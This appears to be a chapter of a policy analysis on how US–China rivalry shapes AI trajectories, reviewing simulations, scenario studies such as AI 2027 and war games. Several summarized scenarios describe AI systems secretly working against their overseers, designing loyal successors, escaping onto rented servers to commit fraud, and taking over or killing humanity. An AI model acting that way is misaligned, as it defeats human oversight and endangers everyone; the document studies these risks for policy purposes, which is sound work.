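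A leading state can also restrain itself before any agreement, in the hope that its rival will follow. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. The two governments had not negotiated a treaty or inspections. Both sides gave up little security because the Cold War was ending, and both wanted to keep the weapons out of the wrong hands as the Soviet Union fell apart. By contrast, Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 did not persuade Soviet officials to give up theirs.

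A unilateral step is more convincing if a state that was secretly racing would not take it and if the rival can confirm it. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. One measure on the project's list would require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research. That would put a developer in a race at a disadvantage. If American inspectors could prove compliance without revealing secrets, Chinese officials could check the same evidence. The rule would also slow China somewhat, even if Beijing ignored it.

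How much the leader can reduce the risk by pausing alone depends on whether the first country to complete the takeoff also removes the danger from the other's AI. If it does, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent in Gan's simulation. A joint pause of the same length does only slightly better, at 27 percent, although pausing alone uses up the leader's whole lead. If the follower's AI remains dangerous, the leader's pause only cuts the risk from 99 to 94 percent.

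The timing of restraint also affects the risk. A domestic cap on the monthly risk from American AI would slow the leader most in the last and most dangerous stage. In Gan's simulation, the follower then catches up with its own unrestrained systems, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 80 to 97 percent. Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff, with 5 percent of computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety, lowers that chance to 41 percent and keeps the leader ahead. A government that restrains its companies without an agreement would therefore do better to start early and slow them steadily than to wait until the danger is obvious.

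## How far apart the outcomes lie: scenarios and simulation games

Gan's simulations track a few quantities, such as computing power and risk, and leave out elections, spies, leaks and panics. Scenario studies include these by describing how a possible future unfolds, usually year by year.

A good scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent and where it could have gone another way. Writing out the steps exposes gaps, such as a government acting on information that nobody would have given it. But a scenario doesn't show how likely the sequence is. If it has ten steps, and each is 90 percent likely given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has only about a 35 percent chance of happening. Added detail makes a scenario less probable, even though it seems more convincing, so readers can take odds from one only if its authors state and defend them.

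Scenarios also leave out whatever their authors didn't think of. African Futures and Innovation, which publishes four possible futures for the world up to 2050, admits that its worst case, a series of wars, does not adequately account for AI systems outside human control.

Some scenarios are written to support a policy. Anthropic (2026) describes two versions of 2028. In one, democracies have a commanding lead because American policymakers tightened controls on chips and on the copying of models. In the other, China is close behind because American policymakers did not tighten them. Judging the policy also requires a third version, in which the United States tightens the controls and China keeps up anyway.

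### A vote of six to four

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) tells one story up to October 2027, with two endings. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has automated its research with a model called Agent-4. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, stole an earlier model and is two months behind. OpenBrain's safety researchers find circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and they want to go back to a weaker model until they understand what is happening. After someone leaks their memo, a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

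In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4. The US government deploys the successor throughout its armed forces, partly to stay ahead of China. Once the AI has enough robots to manage without people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In the slowdown ending, the United States merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. The researchers build a superintelligence that obeys its makers. This gives a small group of executives and officials power over everyone else, and they use that power fairly well. China's superintelligence is out of human control but weaker than the American one, and the American side makes a deal with it.

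Rivalry affects the vote because a pause might hand the lead to China. In October, the reason to hurry is that DeepCent is close behind. In the race ending, AI Futures Project writes, DeepCent has slipped to three months behind by November, and the Chinese leader offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's executives now cite their larger lead as a reason to continue, asking the president, "Why stop when we are winning?"

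The committee may also have had more time than it thought. In August, DeepCent was working at about half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it had fewer chips. At that speed, it would need about four months to make the progress OpenBrain had made in two.

The committee is under pressure from the rivalry and also from its members' own interests, since they would lose power if the research slowed. If they vote to slow down, the rivalry continues. The United States still beats China in that ending, and it can take more care because it has pooled its companies' chips. Comparing the two endings therefore shows the difference between a careless race and a more careful one, but not what would happen if the rivals had agreed to slow down together.

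The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation. It then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control from the same starting point. This was harder because the story had to reach a good outcome from a bad position. The 6–4 vote therefore doesn't mean that the race ending has a 60 percent chance. The group prefers the slowdown to the race but recommends neither as a plan.

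### How the forecast has held up

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted for the leading company. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, when they had predicted June. AI was also speeding up research less than they had expected, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was helping at the start of the year.

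The 65 percent is an average over categories of prediction. Counting all 15 predictions equally raises the average to 75 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo think deserves less weight. At 65 percent of the original pace, the period between fully automated coding and superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. They expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

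The February grade covered only 2025, and progress may have sped up since. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's rough estimate for Anthropic in October was also 1.9, although that figure describes how fast test scores rose. At Anthropic, at least, events may be closer to the scenario's schedule than the grade suggests.

The mistake in *AI 2027* that matters most for competition is the size of the gap between companies. The scenario put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real gap between the top American companies to be two months at most. A shorter gap makes the slowdown ending harder to reach, because a company that went back to a weaker model would soon fall behind its American rivals, even if China did nothing. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) rewrites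 the scenario with two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. In this version, several companies' AI systems could struggle for control with one another as well as with people, a possibility that a story with one dominant company leaves out.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, covers a wider range. Its five scenarios vary in whether AI speeds up its own development or levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings, and the last column of the table gives the main event or condition that separates them.

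| Scenario | Part played by rivalry | The two endings | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Talk of an arms race fades, because AI brings no decisive military advantage | Cheap, useful AI, or a wave of AI-assisted crime | Whether one huge training run works |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate, and China falls over a year behind | A lively market for AI agents, or companies strong enough to defy European governments | How Europe and the companies respond to American limits on open models |
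| Diplomacy | After an AI system escapes, the US and China restrict public releases but not internal work | A licensing treaty, or a pause that both sides start to undo | Whether researchers learn to detect deception by AI |
| Arms race | Both governments back secret projects and attack each other's power supplies | War, or an uneasy truce between three blocs | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it, and whether Washington makes concessions |
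| Take-off | Developers skip safety work that might cost them six months | Abundance under AI management, or an AI takeover | Whether the AI systems share human aims |

The number of scenarios that end well or badly does not show how likely either outcome is. The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. These have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. They considered giving probabilities but decided not to.

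Some of those choices limit what the study can show about competition. The researchers excluded any arms race in which AI had not begun to automate AI research, because they thought governments would not treat slower AI as a security priority. The study therefore can't show whether the United States and China would race over AI that only improved steadily, though both already treat AI as a matter of national power. The researchers also assumed at first that an arms race would end in acute conflict. They added the truce after outside experts suggested that states might behave more cautiously, so it reflects what experts thought was possible and isn't evidence that peace is as likely as war.

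The study attributes little of the difference in speed to rivalry between governments. It assumes that the computing power used in the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 3.25 a year in both Diplomacy and Arms race. Growth is fastest, at a factor of 3.5, in Take-off, where governments support private companies instead of running projects themselves. In Arms race, war even slows AI development, because the invasion of Taiwan disrupts the supply of chips.

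The centre finished the scenarios in April 2025, so readers can now compare their early dates with events. In Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026, while in Take-off, AI has doubled the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026. METR's findings at Anthropic fit Take-off much better, though that doesn't make the rest of that scenario more likely.

The Diplomacy scenario looks too hopeful so far. In it, an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly by fraud. The US president then asks American companies to pause new deployments, and governments pool money for safety research. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a comparable shock. It preceded an agreement between the American and Chinese governments on an incident channel, much like the hotline in the scenario, but Trump continued to reject a slowdown. This is only one case, but it suggests that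 a limited incident may improve communication without producing restraint.

### What RAND and the official reports add

RAND's 2025 study, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Barry Pavel and colleagues, concentrates on who gains power. Its eight scenarios vary in how centralised AGI development is and whom AGI strengthens. The United States and its allies come out ahead in some and their rivals in others, and the set includes one in which AI itself takes power. The study treats centralisation as a key influence on which states rise or fall. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, competition puts pressure on a committee of ten people. The two studies therefore suggest different remedies, with RAND's focused on who controls the chips and laboratories years beforehand and the AI Futures Project's on who sits on the committee and what they know.

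The ranges of outcomes in official reports mostly leave out competition between states. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, AI progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and AI that speeds up AI research could cause an acceleration. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

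These ranges describe what AI might be able to do, not who would control it or whether states would fight over it. The safety report discusses competitive pressure, but as a reason developers may neglect risks. Neither report estimates how much slower AI would develop without rivalry. Their ranges would be wide even if one careful organisation built all the world's AI, because nobody knows whether present methods will keep working.

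The similarities between these studies are not independent confirmation, because the studies draw on some of the same experts, who may share blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Jeff Alstott of RAND advised the Centre for Future Generations, which also used computing estimates from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own.

### When people play out the race

In simulation games, players make the decisions that a scenario's writers would otherwise make. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, in which players take the roles of governments and technology companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, draws its lessons from facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

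Racing repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold. Theft and hacking mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the direction of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that cooperation between states was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

These findings are the facilitators' judgments about recurring patterns, so they don't measure how often players raced or cooperated. Facilitators remember dramatic games better than dull ones and know what the designers built the game to teach, both of which could bias their judgments.

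The game's design may shape players' behaviour in other ways. If safety work uses up a turn and the first team to reach powerful AI gains a large advantage, players who race are responding to the rules. The trade-off between speed and safety is an assumption here, as it is in the mathematical models. A game that lasts an afternoon also makes treaties too easy to agree, because players don't have to persuade a parliament or reassure an army. Other parts of cooperation become too hard, because players can't spend years building trust or train a corps of inspectors.

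A known endpoint can also distort a game. Players who know they are in the last round have no future cooperation to protect, so they lose little by cheating. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by ending their two-pound race at random, which isn't possible in an exercise with a fixed closing time.

More recent exercises have similar limits. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while developing *AI 2027* and says they forced its writers to be much more concrete. Because the exercises helped produce the scenario, they can't independently test it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* games, from 2025, players act as senior American security officials during an AI crisis. Such a game can show what officials would want to know and which powers they lack, but it shows much less about how Beijing would respond, because the designers supply the rival's moves.

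A more informative exercise would give many groups the same starting position and randomly vary one rule between them, such as whether inspectors can enter data centres. If groups with inspectors kept their agreements more often, the difference would be evidence about the effect of inspection, even though no group behaved quite like a real government.

### What competition does to the range

None of these studies supports the strongest claim about the range of outcomes, that rivalry has already removed every careful path. Diplomacy includes a licensing treaty, and Plan A would spread development over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But including a path in a study shows only that it can be imagined. The evidence that competition changes the odds of different outcomes is better, though uneven.

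| Feature of the trajectory | Effect of competition | How it happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Makes fast development more likely, and adds a chance of sudden interruption | Fear of a rival draws money and chips into research, while a war could cut off the supply of chips | Moderate for the hurry, from models and officials' statements. Only scenarios for the interruption |
| Safety effort | Makes less effort more likely, without ruling out more | Delay costs a developer its position, though rivals may also find one another's faults | Moderate, from models and from Anthropic's weakened pledge. The pauses of 2026 count against the strictest version |
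| Who leads | Widens the range for now, and could narrow it later | Rivals copy and overtake one another, but a small lead may grow once AI does the research | Good for the present, since leads are short. Speculative for the future |
| How rivals relate | Widens the range in both directions | Fear of domination is a motive for sabotage and war, and also for deterrence and treaties | Good that such outcomes are possible, from the Cold War. Poor on how likely each one is |

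How much competition between states affects the speed of AI development is especially uncertain. In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 69 months under a common rule instead of 18. In the Centre for Future Generations' projections, an arms race and a period of diplomacy begin with the same growth in computing power. The results differ partly because Gan assumed that companies under a common rule would accept whatever delay was best for them all, while the centre assumed that governments would hesitate until an accident forced them to act. The centre's assumption is closer to what governments have done so far.

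A joint project would lower the risk of war by removing competition between states. Letting one state win would also remove competition, but it could raise the risk of war, at least until the victory was complete, because other states might fear a sole developer even more than a close rival.

### When rivals do some good

Several developers can study safety in different ways and check one another's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misbehaviour. A single developer might have used one method everywhere, with nobody to point out that it didn't work. But rivals also repeat one another's research and keep some of it secret, and a developer's warnings help only if governments listen. In both Diplomacy and Take-off, a cautious company called EthosAI urges governments to restrain AI. Its warning leads to talks between Washington and Beijing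 in Diplomacy, but the American government ignores it in Take-off.

Competition also makes AI cheaper and gives customers an alternative. In one ending of Big AI, a European company offers a model nearly as good as the American ones, so Europe can keep its rules even when an American company leaves in protest. In the other ending, Europe has no good substitute, and the threat of withdrawal alone endangers its economy. But the cheapest alternatives are often open models, which their makers can't recall. In the worse ending of Plateau, outsiders remove the safeguards from one such model within months, and criminals use the modified model to attack businesses and city governments.

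Rivalry may also keep any one group from controlling everything. The better ending of *AI 2027* depends on the goodwill of a small committee that nobody else can remove. Strong competitors could prevent such a concentration of power, provided none of them gets far ahead and their AI systems obey them. If the systems don't obey, having several may not help. In the takeover ending of Take-off, AI systems with conflicting goals bargain with one another, agree on a common successor and leave people out of the settlement.

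### What politics could settle

Government decisions can reduce some of the uncertainty about AI, but some of it depends on facts about the technology that no government chooses. In the Centre for Future Generations' study, the endings of Big AI and Arms race diverge mainly because of what governments and companies decide, while those of Plateau, Diplomacy and Take-off diverge mainly because of what researchers discover or how the AI turns out. A treaty could rule out a secret state project, but it couldn't make a failed training run succeed or guarantee that a method for controlling superintelligence exists.

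Politics can still affect how soon people learn the answers. In the worse ending of Diplomacy, the United States and China ban the public release of their strongest models. Outside scientists then have to test their safety methods on weaker models, which may not be able to hide deception in the same way. The ban reduces the danger from terrorists but prolongs the uncertainty about control. Giving trusted scientists access to the strongest models would have shortened that uncertainty, but both governments fear revealing military secrets to each other.

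The outcome of the committee's vote in *AI 2027* depends on both kinds of uncertainty. Slowing down was a political choice, but it saved people only because the researchers then found a way to control the AI. If the problem had been harder, four or five extra months of work might not have been enough. The committee would then have had to vote again, with DeepCent level or ahead.
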